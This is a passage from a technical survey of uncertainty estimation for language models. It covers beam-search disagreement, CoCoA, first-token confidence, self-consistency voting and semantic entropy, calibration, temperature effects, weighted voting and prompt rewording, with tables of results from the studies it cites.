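| Qwen 3 8B instruct | 0.289 | 0.327 | 0.355 |

Beam search did slightly better than sampling on all six models. The gain on Qwen 3 8B base was negligible, and several of the other gains were no larger than the reported margins of error, which ranged from about 0.02 to 0.07. Switching from sequence probability to disagreement usually made a bigger difference than switching from samples to beams.

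Gemma 3 4B instruct is the exception. Its weighted disagreement score of 0.252 stayed below the 0.292 of plain sequence probability, which needs only one greedy answer. Switching from samples to beams also lowered the PRR on the two sets of factual questions, where the method should work best, from 0.549 to 0.413 on TriviaQA and from 0.415 to 0.321 on WebQuestions. The average rose only because of large gains on the other sets. These results are a reason to compare beams with sequence probability before using them with an instruction-tuned model.

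On TriviaQA and CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, the advantage of beam search over sampling also shrank as answers got longer, and became negligible at about seven tokens. When answers are longer, samples seldom repeat each other and a handful of beams covers less of the distribution. All six datasets called for short answers, so the tests don't show how well the method would work on paragraphs.

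Fewer than ten beams are enough. The PRR levelled off at about five beams on TriviaQA with all three base models, and at two on multiple-choice science questions. A single beam is useless because it only compares the greedy answer with itself.

Some beams can differ only in spelling. When asked what currency Cyprus uses, Gemma 3 4B produced ten beams. Five were "Euro", "euro", "Euros", "EURO" and "euros", and the other five all began with some form of "Cyprus" or "Cypriot". The similarity measure can count such variants as agreeing, but they take up places that other meanings could have filled. The score still worked here, giving a disagreement of 0.80 for the answer under test, "Cyprus pound", which is the country's former currency.

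The weights mattered less than the variety. In a smaller test with 500 questions from each of two sets, beams with equal weights beat random samples in all four combinations of model and question set. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, equal weights also beat probability weights, by 0.668 to 0.623.

Fadeeva and colleagues also tried a hybrid that fills part of the list with beam search, draws the rest at random from the remaining texts, and divides the leftover probability among those draws. In the bridge example, two beams and one random draw give a disagreement of exactly 0.65, because every remaining text disagrees with 1913. On real questions the hybrid sometimes did better than plain beam search, but the best split between beams and draws varied with the model and the questions, so plain beam search is the simpler default.

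### Multiplying disagreement by improbability

Disagreement ignores how probable the chosen text itself is, except through its share of the list. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, put that information back by multiplying:

CoCoA = −ln p(chosen answer | prompt) × disagreement

When the chosen answer is the greedy one, the first factor is the greedy score from the previous section. Other versions replace this factor with perplexity or mean token entropy. For "1913" in the bridge example, CoCoA is 1.05 × 0.65, or 0.68.

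Multiplying by the disagreement fixes the worst fault of the greedy score. In the earlier case of ten wordings for 1912, all the answers agree, so CoCoA is 0 instead of 2.30. Wording still affects the score somewhat when the answer is in doubt. In the original example, "1912" scores 0.66 and "In 1912" scores 1.04, although they give the same year. When every sample repeats the same mistake, the disagreement is 0, so CoCoA is also 0, indicating no uncertainty, however improbable the text.

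Vashurin and colleagues derive the formula from minimum Bayes risk, a rule for choosing the answer with the lowest expected loss, treating the model's own distribution as the truth. Their loss for a pair of texts is the improbability of the chosen text times its dissimilarity to the other. The improbability doesn't depend on the other text, so it factors out of the average, which gives the product above. A sum would fit the framework equally well, so the case for multiplying rests on the experiments, where the product did better.

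Those experiments used random samples and three base models, on question answering, translation and summarisation. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, as average PRR, are typical of the pattern:

| Score | Questions | Translation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.409 | 0.399 | 0.328 |
| Disagreement | 0.437 | 0.421 | 0.024 |
| CoCoA | 0.451 | 0.519 | 0.378 |
| CoCoA Light | 0.449 | 0.502 | 0.358 |

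Multiplying the two scores improved on the better one alone, by a small amount for questions and by the most for translation. On summaries, disagreement alone was almost useless, but multiplying the other score by it still helped.

CoCoA needs several answers for every question, and *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this may take too much computation where speed is critical. CoCoA Light avoids this by training a small network to predict the disagreement from the model's internal activations as the model writes the greedy answer. Training requires samples but not the correct answers, and afterwards each question needs only one greedy answer. CoCoA Light lost little accuracy, as the table shows.

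Fadeeva and colleagues replaced the samples in CoCoA with beams. With sequence probability as the first factor, this raised the average PRR on all six models, by 0.012 to 0.031. On Gemma 3 4B instruct, where weighted disagreement had done badly, CoCoA with beams reached 0.345 and beat sequence probability. The simpler weighted disagreement was slightly better on the three base models and Qwen 3 8B instruct.

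### The first token and its alternatives

When answers are very short, the choice of first token settles most of the answer, and the network computes the probabilities of all the alternatives anyway. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, turn them into a score. They take the 100 most probable tokens at the first position that carries content, rescale their probabilities to sum to 1, and compute

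first-token confidence = 1 − entropy / ln 100

The score is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. For the bridge it is 1 − 1.47/4.61, or 0.68.

In tests on two sets of factual questions with three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the first-token measure had an average AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for agreement in meaning among ten samples. The difference was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and question set, so the safer conclusion is that the first token matched the samples with about an eleventh of the generation compute. Gabriel and Wang didn't test sequence probability, which takes just as little compute, so it's unclear whether using the first token alone is better than scoring the whole greedy answer. The first token can also mislead. In the bridge example, "In" and "1912" would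 count as different answers, and two people called John would count as the same one.

An older idea follows the alternatives to see where they lead. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, took the ten most probable first tokens, continued each one greedily, and chose among the ten resulting texts by the margin of the answer:

margin = average over the answer's tokens of (probability of the top token − probability of the runner-up)

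One test problem was to find the total price of 16 glasses at $5 each when every second glass costs 60% of that. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-2 Large began its response with an incorrect answer, $60, with a margin of 0.029. A branch that started from a much lower-ranked first token worked through the calculation and reached the correct answer, $64, with a margin of 0.994.

On the first 100 problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, choosing the branch with the largest margin got 72% right, compared with 44% for greedy decoding and 37% for choosing the most probable of the ten branches. Choosing by probability did badly because a short guess is often more probable than a long calculation. Beam search has the same weakness. With Mistral-7B on the full set, ten beams got 6.7% right, greedy decoding 9.9% and first-token branching 25.1%. A list of the most probable texts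 represents a model's short answers well, but it can consist of guesses when the problem needs working out.

On those 100 problems, 88% of the branches with the largest margin contained reasoning, so a large margin was mostly a sign that the model had reasoned. Telling right reasoning from wrong is harder, and Bahuguna's measurements showed that the probabilities of answer tokens are much less useful for that. So choosing the branch with the largest margin had less of an advantage over greedy decoding once a prompt asked PaLM-2 Large to reason. Greedy decoding then got 75.1% on GSM8K, and the branch with the largest margin got 78.6%. Adding up the margins of all branches that reached the same answer raised this to 87.0%, slightly above the 85.3% for a majority vote among ten samples. Many current models reason without such a prompt, so first-token branching now matters mainly as evidence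 that greedy decoding can hide an ability the model has.

In *GCoT-Decoding*, Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that the highest-ranked first tokens often lead to near-copies of the same wrong solution. Their method instead branches on the tokens ranked 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, adds new branches where the probability of a chosen token dips, and groups the final answers by meaning. Compared with the original method, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 36.3% to 41.7% with Llama 3.1 8B, but lowered it from 21.9% to 18.0% with Mistral-7B and from 25.4% to 21.8% with Gemma-7B. Its clearer benefit is that it also handles free-text answers, where the original method has trouble locating the answer and matching it across branches.

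### Answers ranked below "unsure"

Many prompts allow a model to reply "unsure", and the first token of this reply can be only slightly more probable than the first token of a correct answer. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how often that happens. When a model replied "unsure", they went down the list of most probable tokens and skipped any that began with "uns", had fewer than three characters or were common function words. They added the first remaining token to the prompt and let the model continue.

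The largest gain was for Llama 3 70B, whose accuracy rose from 11.2% to 23.0% on questions about the most popular subjects in DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. Most gains were much smaller. Llama 3 8B went from 9.8% to 13.6% on the same questions, and Mistral-7B from 16.5% to 16.7%.

Accuracy rises when forcing an answer produces a correct one, but it does not fall when a harmless "unsure" becomes a false statement. Even in the best case, 77% of the questions still got no correct answer. Tao and colleagues therefore present the filter as a tool for analysis, not as a way to run a model. For measuring uncertainty, the runner-up is more useful as a candidate to check than as a replacement answer.

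The broader estimate of hidden knowledge is less reliable. It counts a question as known if any of the top k tokens shares three consecutive characters with the correct answer, so the token "ing" would count as a match for "Washington". For Llama 3 8B on the popular DBpedia subjects, the share of questions counted as known rises from 48.3% with the top 5 tokens to 90.5% with the top 100, but longer lists also bring more accidental matches. Accuracy after forcing an answer is better evidence because the model has to complete the answer, although it can't detect knowledge that never leads to a correct answer.

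## Sampling many answers and measuring agreement

Repeated sampling needs only the model's answers, whereas greedy scores and beam search need token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. A program asks the same question K times, groups the answers by meaning and counts the answers in each group.

The counts give two common scores:

agreement rate = answers in the largest group / K

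semantic entropy = −Σ over groups share × ln(share)

The agreement rate measures confidence in one answer, while semantic entropy measures uncertainty across the whole distribution of answers. If five of ten answers name the same year, the agreement rate is 0.5 however the other five are split. Semantic entropy is 0.69 if those five all name one other year and 1.50 if they name five different years.

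### From majority votes to semantic entropy

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency in 2022 to improve a model's answers. The model samples several chains of reasoning, and the program returns the most frequent final answer. This helps when sound reasoning tends to reach the same answer and mistakes lead to many different ones. Researchers later began using the agreement rate as a measure of confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) lists several systems that now rely on it to decide when to stop sampling, pass a question to a more expensive model, or abstain.

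Final answers are easy to match when they are numbers or option letters, but free text has to be compared by meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy for this in 2023. They put two answers in the same group if each follows from the other, as judged by a smaller language model. Their original version adds up the sequence probabilities of the sampled texts in each group. A later version counts the samples in each group instead, so it also works without token probabilities.

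In the bridge example, the five texts have an entropy of 1.47 nats, and the four years have an entropy of 1.19. The difference is the uncertainty about how to write 1912. Its two wordings have a combined probability of 0.45, split two to one. A two-to-one split has an entropy of 0.64, so the wording contributes 0.45 × 0.64 = 0.29 nats.

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) describes three ways to form the groups. A program can convert the answers to a standard form, so that "42" and "42.0" match. It can compare numerical representations of the texts and group those that are close. Or it can use a language model to sort the answers. Each method can merge different answers, which inflates agreement, or split one answer into several groups, which can change which answer comes out as most common. Counting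 exact texts would usually cause such a change in the bridge example.

### How many samples

The share of K sampled answers that are 1912 has a standard error, or typical random error, of √(0.45 × 0.55 / K). That is 0.16 with ten samples and 0.05 with a hundred.

Small samples also bias the estimates. The program reports whichever group is largest, so with ten samples the agreement rate averages about 0.52 instead of 0.45. Rare answers often fail to appear, so the estimated entropy averages 1.02 instead of 1.19. Both errors understate the model's uncertainty. The reported answer can also change, since 1913 appears more often than 1912 in about 30% of sets of ten samples and still in about 12% of sets of a hundred.

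Mouzouni gives a simple guarantee for cases where the right answer has a probability p above one half. The vote picks it with probability at least 1 − δ if

K ≥ ln(1/δ) / [2 × (p − 0.5)²]

With p = 0.7 and 99% certainty, 58 samples are enough if they are independent. Samples can be correlated if, for example, the provider updates the model partway through. With a correlation of ρ, K samples are equivalent to about K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ] independent ones. If ρ is 0.1, fifty samples are equivalent to about 8.5 independent ones, and taking more samples can't raise that number above ten.

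### The vote margin

Even an unlimited number of independent samples only reveals which answer the model favours. Whether voting then helps depends on the vote margin, which Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, define as

margin = p(right answer) − p(most probable wrong answer)

If the bridge opened in 1912, the margin is 0.45 − 0.35, or 0.10. If it opened in 1913, the margin is −0.10.

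With a positive margin, more votes make the right answer more likely to win. Li and Long state a bound for a model with m possible answers, where p is the probability of the right answer and q that of its strongest rival:

chance that the vote is wrong ≤ (m − 1) × e^(−K × s), where s = −ln[1 − (√p − √q)²]

The rate s depends heavily on the gap. For two answers at 0.7 and 0.3, s is 0.087, and 35 votes guarantee a 95% chance of the right result. For the bridge, s is only 0.0063, and the formula gives about 650 votes. This bound is conservative, and a little over 200 votes would be enough in practice.

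With a negative margin, the chance that the right answer wins instead shrinks exponentially as samples are added. If 1913 is correct, a single random draw is right 35% of the time, a vote among a hundred draws about 13% of the time, and a vote among a thousand almost never. The agreement rate settles at 0.45 whether or not the leading year is correct. More samples narrow the margin of error on that rate, which can make the result look more trustworthy, but they provide no evidence that the leading year is right. Checking that requires questions with known answers.

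Li and Long measured how often the margin is negative on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems, by sampling nine solutions to each. Wrong answers outvoted the right one on 28.4% of the problems with gpt-4.1-mini and on 27.2% with Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, the right answer appeared at least once but was outvoted on 6.6% of the problems. Li and Long cut every solution off at 1,024 tokens, which probably raised these figures.

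### Fifty samples per question

Ding's audit is a large-scale test of the agreement rate as a measure of confidence. Students in a graduate computer science course, 53 in all, sampled three OpenAI models (gpt-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano) at temperature 1. They drew 50 answers to each question they were assigned, for a total of 265,000. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Several students usually sampled the same question, each with their own prompt.

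Ding measured the rank correlation between the agreement rate and whether the most common answer was right. It was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt type and question set, but it ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. It was generally stronger on AIME, where a model that is guessing has hundreds of ways to disagree with itself. On GPQA, even random guesses agree about a quarter of the time. The GPQA results show how far agreement and accuracy can diverge:

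| Model | Average agreement | Most common answer right | Correlation | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.21 | 50% | 50% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.82 | 52% | 0.35 | 62% | 36% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, asked to reason | 0.79 | 58% | 0.38 | 59% | 28% |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.20 | 77% | 48% |

The largest model, gpt-4.1, gave the most consistent answers but was no more accurate than mini. On questions where it gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. Nobody had recorded the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 of the questions using recorded versions. Agreement was again higher for gpt-4.1, at 0.89 compared with 0.82 for mini, and both models answered 48% of the questions correctly.

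Some of this agreement came from the order of the options. Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions and found that the content of the most common answer stayed the same across orderings for only 35% of the questions with mini and 56% with gpt-4.1. Both models picked the last option too rarely, whatever it contained. Some GPQA questions also appear to be ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, so the true error rate at high agreement may be somewhat below 48%.

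Stated confidence and P(True) did no better than agreement. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. On 50 GPQA questions with gpt-4.1-mini, agreement correlated with correctness at 0.31, stated confidence at 0.21, and P(True) at 0.19. With so few questions, the differences could easily be due to chance.

Agreement was more useful for deciding how many samples to draw. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once a consensus has formed. The rule reduced the average number of samples from 50 to 19.8 without changing the share of majority answers that were wrong.

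The gpt-4.1 models date from April 2025 and were not specially trained to reason, so the 48% is not an estimate for current models. Ding found a similar pattern in a smaller check on three Claude models, which reasoned internally before answering each of 48 GPQA questions ten times. Claude Opus 4.7, the largest, had an average agreement of 0.94, and its agreement was at least 80% on 88% of the questions. Its most common answer was right 58% of the time, compared with 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its agreement was also less closely related to correctness, with a correlation of 0.44 compared with 0.74 for Sonnet. The accuracy gap is only two or three questions, so the safest reading is that the larger model's higher agreement brought no visible gain in accuracy.

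The two companies' models also made many of the same mistakes. When gpt-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 15 questions for Haiku 4.5, 10 of 14 for Sonnet and 6 of 12 for Opus. By chance, they would have matched on 27% to 38% of these questions. Tan and colleagues found much less overlap between Llama's and Qwen's errors, but they counted only errors that both models repeated in every sample, and their questions didn't offer every model the same few wrong options. So a second model is probably a weaker check on multiple-choice questions than on open ones.

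### Why wrong answers agree

Bahuguna drew 64 answers to each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions from two small models and compared the expected accuracy of a 64-way vote with that of a single sample for each question. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on individual questions tended to be larger than the losses.

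These percentages are less surprising than they sound. On a question where a wrong answer leads, a single sample still has some chance of being right, and voting removes it. A model whose votes are right on about a third of the questions must have many such cases. The more troubling finding is that agreement barely identified them:

| Agreement rate | Qwen2.5-7B, right | Llama-3-8B, right |
|---|---|---|
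| 0.25 to 0.50 | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 52.5% | 28.6% |

For Llama, which was barely better than guessing on single samples, higher agreement carried no useful information, and Bahuguna could not explain why. He also tried a rule that accepts the leading answer if at least six of eight samples agree and otherwise takes a vote among 64. This rule used fewer samples than always voting among 64 but was no more accurate.

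Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Ding's data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* to test whether wrong answers agree simply because each question has one attractive wrong answer. For every set of 50 samples whose most common answer was wrong, they used the other students' samples to estimate how likely the model was to give each answer to that question. They then simulated independent draws with those probabilities and compared the simulated agreement with the real agreement.

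Fixed preferences reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. Zhang and colleagues then collected their own samples from five open-weight models, using the same prompt throughout, and the simulation reproduced essentially all the agreement for every model. This is expected, because repeated samples from one prompt are independent draws from one distribution. The samples agree on a wrong answer because the model's distribution for that question favours it, not because a separate mechanism pulls them together. Why the distribution favours that answer remains unknown.

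The unexplained part of Ding's data probably reflects the different prompts, although Zhang and colleagues caution that their comparison can't separate the effects of the prompts from those of the models. Another of their results also suggests that the prompt matters. They compared pairs of 50-sample runs in which different students had put the same GPQA question to gpt-4.1-mini. The most common answer differed in 40% of the pairs, and in 17% even when agreement was at least 98%. Sampling noise almost never reverses a lead that large, so something else, most likely the prompt, must have changed the distribution of answers. An agreement rate measured with one prompt can't reveal this instability.

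### When agreement is calibrated

Agreement among sampled answers is a well-calibrated measure of confidence in base models that answer directly. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, which penalizes any gap between the most common answer's share of the samples and its accuracy.

The size of the penalty is easy to work out for the first section's example of a leading answer with a share of 70% and an accuracy of 60%. Scaling its share down to 60%, and scaling the other answers up from 30% to 40%, changes the average training loss per question by

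−0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) − 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3) = −0.023 nats

A model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions when the leading answer's share matches its accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when no such adjustment, based only on that share, can lower the model's loss on those questions.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether calibration depends on a model being able to predict its own answers in advance, using five Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics. They trained a small add-on for each model to predict its distribution of final answers directly from the question. Models whose add-ons predicted this distribution more accurately were better calibrated. Calibration did not improve with general ability, so a more accurate base model is not necessarily better calibrated. The researchers also expect calibration to fail on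 questions about popular misconceptions, where the training text favours the wrong answer.

Post-training can remove the penalty. Suppose that, on questions of a certain type, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and the model can't tell which case it faces. If it answers A with probability a, and a right answer earns a reward of 1, the expected reward is

0.6a + 0.4(1 − a) = 0.4 + 0.2a

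The reward is highest at a = 1, so training pushes the model to answer A every time, and an answer that is right 60% of the time ends up with 100% agreement. The pretraining loss would be lowest at a = 0.6. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) also argues that overconfidence is a structural result of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Near-certainty learned on the training questions carries over to similar questions where the same answer is wrong.

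A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B supports the distinction between training methods. Nakkiran and colleagues tested the base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and that same version after further training on human preferences. Fine-tuning on examples uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, and that version stayed fairly well calibrated, like the base model. The version trained on preferences was much less well calibrated. The comparison covers only one family of models, but all three share the same pretraining, which makes the effect of later training easier to isolate.

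Written reasoning made base models underconfident on mathematics, as the first section described. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on grade-school problems, but they were overconfident on harder, competition-level ones. Because the same model can need its agreement rate corrected upwards on one task and downwards on another, the correction has to be estimated on questions like the ones the model will face.

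Training might also correct the distribution of answers directly. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) bases each sampled answer's reward on both its correctness and its agreement with the other samples. This changes how often the model gives each answer, whereas most earlier methods train it to report more accurate confidence in answers it would have given anyway.

### The effect of temperature

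An agreement rate describes the distribution that the program actually sampled from, and temperature changes that distribution. Take a question with two one-word answers at 0.7 and 0.3, and a base model that is well calibrated at temperature 1:

| Temperature | Share of the leading answer | How often it is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.64 | 70% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 70% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 70% |

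The leading answer is equally likely to be right in every row, so at most one temperature can give a calibrated share. For a base model that answers directly, theory and experiment both suggest that this temperature is 1. A higher temperature could in principle correct an overconfident post-trained model, but someone would have to find the right value by testing the model on questions with known answers.

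Temperature never changes which answer is most likely when answers are one token long. It can change the most likely answer when answers have several wordings, as in the bridge example at temperature 0.5, or when they follow a chain of reasoning. Temperature affects every token in the chain, and no simple formula gives its effect on the final answers.

Agreement rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, as did Ding, while Bahuguna, Li and Long, and Zhang and colleagues in their own experiments used 0.7. An answer with 80% agreement at 0.7 may have noticeably less at 1. Reading the share as the model's own probability requires sampling at temperature 1 with top-p trimming turned off.

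### Weighting the votes

A plain vote counts a careless solution as much as a careful one. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, weight each vote by the model's confidence in that particular solution. Their method, CISC, obtains a confidence c for every sample and converts it into a weight:

weight of sample i = exp(cᵢ / T) / Σ over all samples exp(cⱼ / T)

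The answer with the largest total weight wins. T is a temperature for the weights, separate from the sampling temperature. A very high T gives every vote the same weight, as in a plain vote. With a very low T, the most confident sample determines the answer.

Even modest weights can reduce the number of samples a vote needs. With two possible answers and a model that is right 60% of the time, an unweighted vote needs 40 samples to be right 90% of the time. Taubenfeld and colleagues calculate that fewer than ten would be enough if right answers counted double.

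They tested CISC on nine instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with four sets of reasoning questions. The table gives averages for four sources of confidence. For P(True), the model judged its solution with a 1 or a 0, and the probability of "1" served as the confidence. The last column gives how often a right solution had a higher confidence than a wrong solution to the same question:

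| Source of confidence | Plain votes needed to match ten weighted ones | Calibration error after rescaling | Right solution scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written 0 or 1 | 11.1 | 0.005 | 52.2% |
| Written score from 0 to 100 | 14.4 | 0.046 | 56.1% |
| Length-normalised probability | 14.6 | 0.090 | 59.0% |
| P(True) | 18.6 | 0.030 | 62.3% |

P(True) saved the most samples, and reading it adds only about twenty prompt tokens and one output token per solution. CISC improved accuracy by only about 1% in relative terms when both methods used ten samples, so it is mainly a way to save computation.

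The best calibrated source of confidence was the least useful for voting. A model could be right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones, and give every easy answer a confidence of 0.95 and every hard one 0.05. Its confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but all the solutions to any one question would get the same weight. Weighted voting needs a score that separates good solutions from bad ones within a question, which calibration doesn't measure. In Bahuguna's data, the probability of the answer token failed to separate them. P(True) probably does better because the model judges the solution after reading all of it.

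*Deep Think with Confidence* applies the same idea to long chains of reasoning, in a method called DeepConf. The method weights each chain's vote by the token confidence described earlier, averaged over all or part of the chain, and can also discard the least confident chains before the vote. The experiments used 512 chains per question, with three reasoning models on five question sets.

Weighting votes by confidence averaged over the whole chain, without discarding any chains, changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points compared with a plain vote in all 14 reported combinations of model and question set. Keeping only the 10% of chains with the highest confidence over their last 2,048 tokens raised accuracy by 2.3 points on average, but the results were uneven. On the 2025 problems from HMMT, a student mathematics tournament, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 83.9% for an 8-billion-parameter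 DeepSeek model but fell from 92.9% to 88.9% for gpt-oss-120B. That set has only 30 problems, so each one counts for more than three points.

The filter also seems to need a very large number of chains. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested similar weights with 128 chains per question, and they barely changed the result of a plain vote. Keeping only the top 10% of chains did worse than a plain vote, because it left about 13 votes, compared with 51 when starting from 512 chains.

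DeepConf can also save computation. It completes 16 chains, uses them to set a confidence threshold, and then stops any later chain when the confidence of its recent tokens falls below that threshold. In the most favourable case, this cut the number of generated tokens by 84.7%.

A model's training affects which part of a reasoning chain has informative confidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that in models trained by reinforcement learning, confidence becomes informative only after the model has settled on an approach. In models trained to imitate a stronger model on their own outputs, confidence is useful early in the chain, but later on it can be higher for worse chains. For the models trained by reinforcement learning, using confidence only from the reliable part of each chain improved on a plain vote by 6.1 points.

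CISC and DeepConf are ways of choosing an answer, and their tests measured accuracy and the amount of computation used. Those tests don't establish that the winning answer's share of the weighted vote is a better measure of confidence than its share of the plain vote. Weighting can select a right answer that a plain vote would have rejected, but it can't help when every sample is wrong.

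## Changing the prompt between answers

A model prompted to name a river in France might output the Loire, the Seine, the Rhône or the Garonne, each with a probability of 0.25. If the prompt asks when an obscure bridge opened, the model might output one of four years with the same probabilities. The semantic entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39, in both cases, although the model is uncertain about the facts only in the second. More samples from the same prompt can't distinguish the two cases, because they only help estimate the four probabilities.

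A program can learn more by changing the prompt and checking whether the answers change with it.

### Rewording the question

Suppose one wording of the bridge question gives 1912 with a probability of 0.9 and 1913 with 0.1, and another wording gives the reverse. With either wording alone, the agreement rate is about 90%. When the program pools the two sets of answers, the rate drops to 50%.

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, split the spread of the pooled answers into two parts:

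total variance = average variance within a wording + variance between the wordings' averages

If 1912 counts as 1 and 1913 as 0, the variance within each wording is 0.09 and the variance between wordings is 0.16. The wording therefore accounts for 64% of the total variance of 0.25. For free text, Cox and colleagues represent each answer as a list of numbers that captures its meaning and add up the variances of those numbers.

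They also tested how to spend a fixed number of samples, for example by drawing six answers from one wording or one answer from each of six. Spreading the samples over several wordings made the uncertainty score better at separating right answers from wrong ones, without lowering accuracy. Separating the variance due to wording from the variance due to sampling takes at least two answers per wording, and even then chance can look like sensitivity to wording. If a model always gives two years equal probability, the share of two answers that name the first year has a variance of 0.125 from sampling alone, so a program has to subtract this noise.

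In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to reword factual and mathematical questions. They discarded any rewording that shared too many words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks of meaning. Thirteen models, including GPT-4.1 and six from the Qwen3 family, answered the questions without random sampling, so any change in their answers came from the wording.

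Rewording the prompt usually changed overall accuracy by less than five points, but it had a much larger effect on individual questions. For GPT-3.5 on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, accuracy was 9.1% with the original wording and 6.8% by majority vote across wordings, yet 39.8% of the questions received different grades (right, wrong or not attempted) depending on the wording. These figures can understate how much the answers changed, because two different wrong answers get the same grade. They can also exaggerate the change in the model's probabilities, because a shift from 0.51 to 0.49 is enough to change an answer chosen without sampling.

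A rewording can also change the meaning of the question. Human annotators checked about 1,250 of the pairs and judged 92 to 98% of them equivalent, depending on the question set. On GSM8K, all 13 models had lower average accuracy across the wordings than on the original wording, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. Some of that loss may come from faulty rewordings, and some from models having seen the original questions in training.

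Rewording is also slow if the program has to generate the new wordings while the user waits. In *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), using six versions of a question took 22.7 to 83.4 times as long as using one.

### Reordering the options

With multiple-choice questions, a program can shuffle the options, which rarely changes the meaning. Four options have 24 orders, but *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) describes two methods that need fewer runs. One uses four rotations, which put every option in every position once, and the other uses only the original order and its reverse. The usual measure is the flip rate, which *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) defines as the share of questions on which the model does not choose the same content in every rotation.

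Flip rates can still be high in recent models. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) tested five models fine-tuned to make choices, several built on Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. On MMLU-Pro, a hard set of questions with up to ten options each, shuffling the options changed 31.4% to 54.9% of their answers.

A high flip rate isn't a direct measure of uncertainty, though. As the number of options rose from 2 to 20, the share of questions on which the model gave its top option a probability below 0.9 rose from 7% to 29% for Gemma 4 12B and from 7% to 24% for Qwen3-8B. Shuffling still changed fewer of Gemma's uncertain answers than Qwen's, because Gemma was less sensitive to order. The flip rate can also be too low to be informative. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reports that Tamba tested four commercial models and could detect a preference for certain positions only when accuracy was roughly between 60% and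 95%.

The larger problem is an answer that is wrong in every version. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, mostly from professional exams. They changed each question in up to ten ways, including rewording, reordering and translation, with three variants of each. The figures below count each combination of a question and a type of change separately:

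| Consistency across variants | Cases | Wrong answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.8 | 20,792 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 2,378 | 801 | 33.7% |

Inconsistent answers were wrong almost six times as often as consistent ones, so consistency was informative. But 60% of the errors were in the consistent group, and in 77.7% of those the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. A repeated error can count up to ten times in these figures, so they don't give the share of questions with such errors. One of the ten changes reversed the question's meaning, so repeating an answer after that change was a mistake.

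Asking for a confidence score may not expose these errors either. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) looked at questions on which a model chose the same wrong option in all four rotations. Every confidence measure it tested stayed between 0.65 and 0.89.

### Showing the model an earlier answer

Rewording the question shows whether the model's answers are stable, but a stable spread of answers can still come from ignorance. A more direct test is to put one of the model's own answers into the prompt and ask again. If the model is guessing a year, adding "1912" should raise the probability of 1912, because the model treats it as new information. If the model has learned that many rivers would be correct, adding "the Loire" gives it no information about which river to name next.

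Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed this test in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (2024). *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) adapts it to computer programs and sets out the steps. The program samples some answers, adds each one to the original prompt and asks the model for another. It then groups the answers by meaning and computes the mutual information between the first answer and the second:

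mutual information = Σ over pairs p(first) × p(second | first) × ln[p(second | first) / p(second)]

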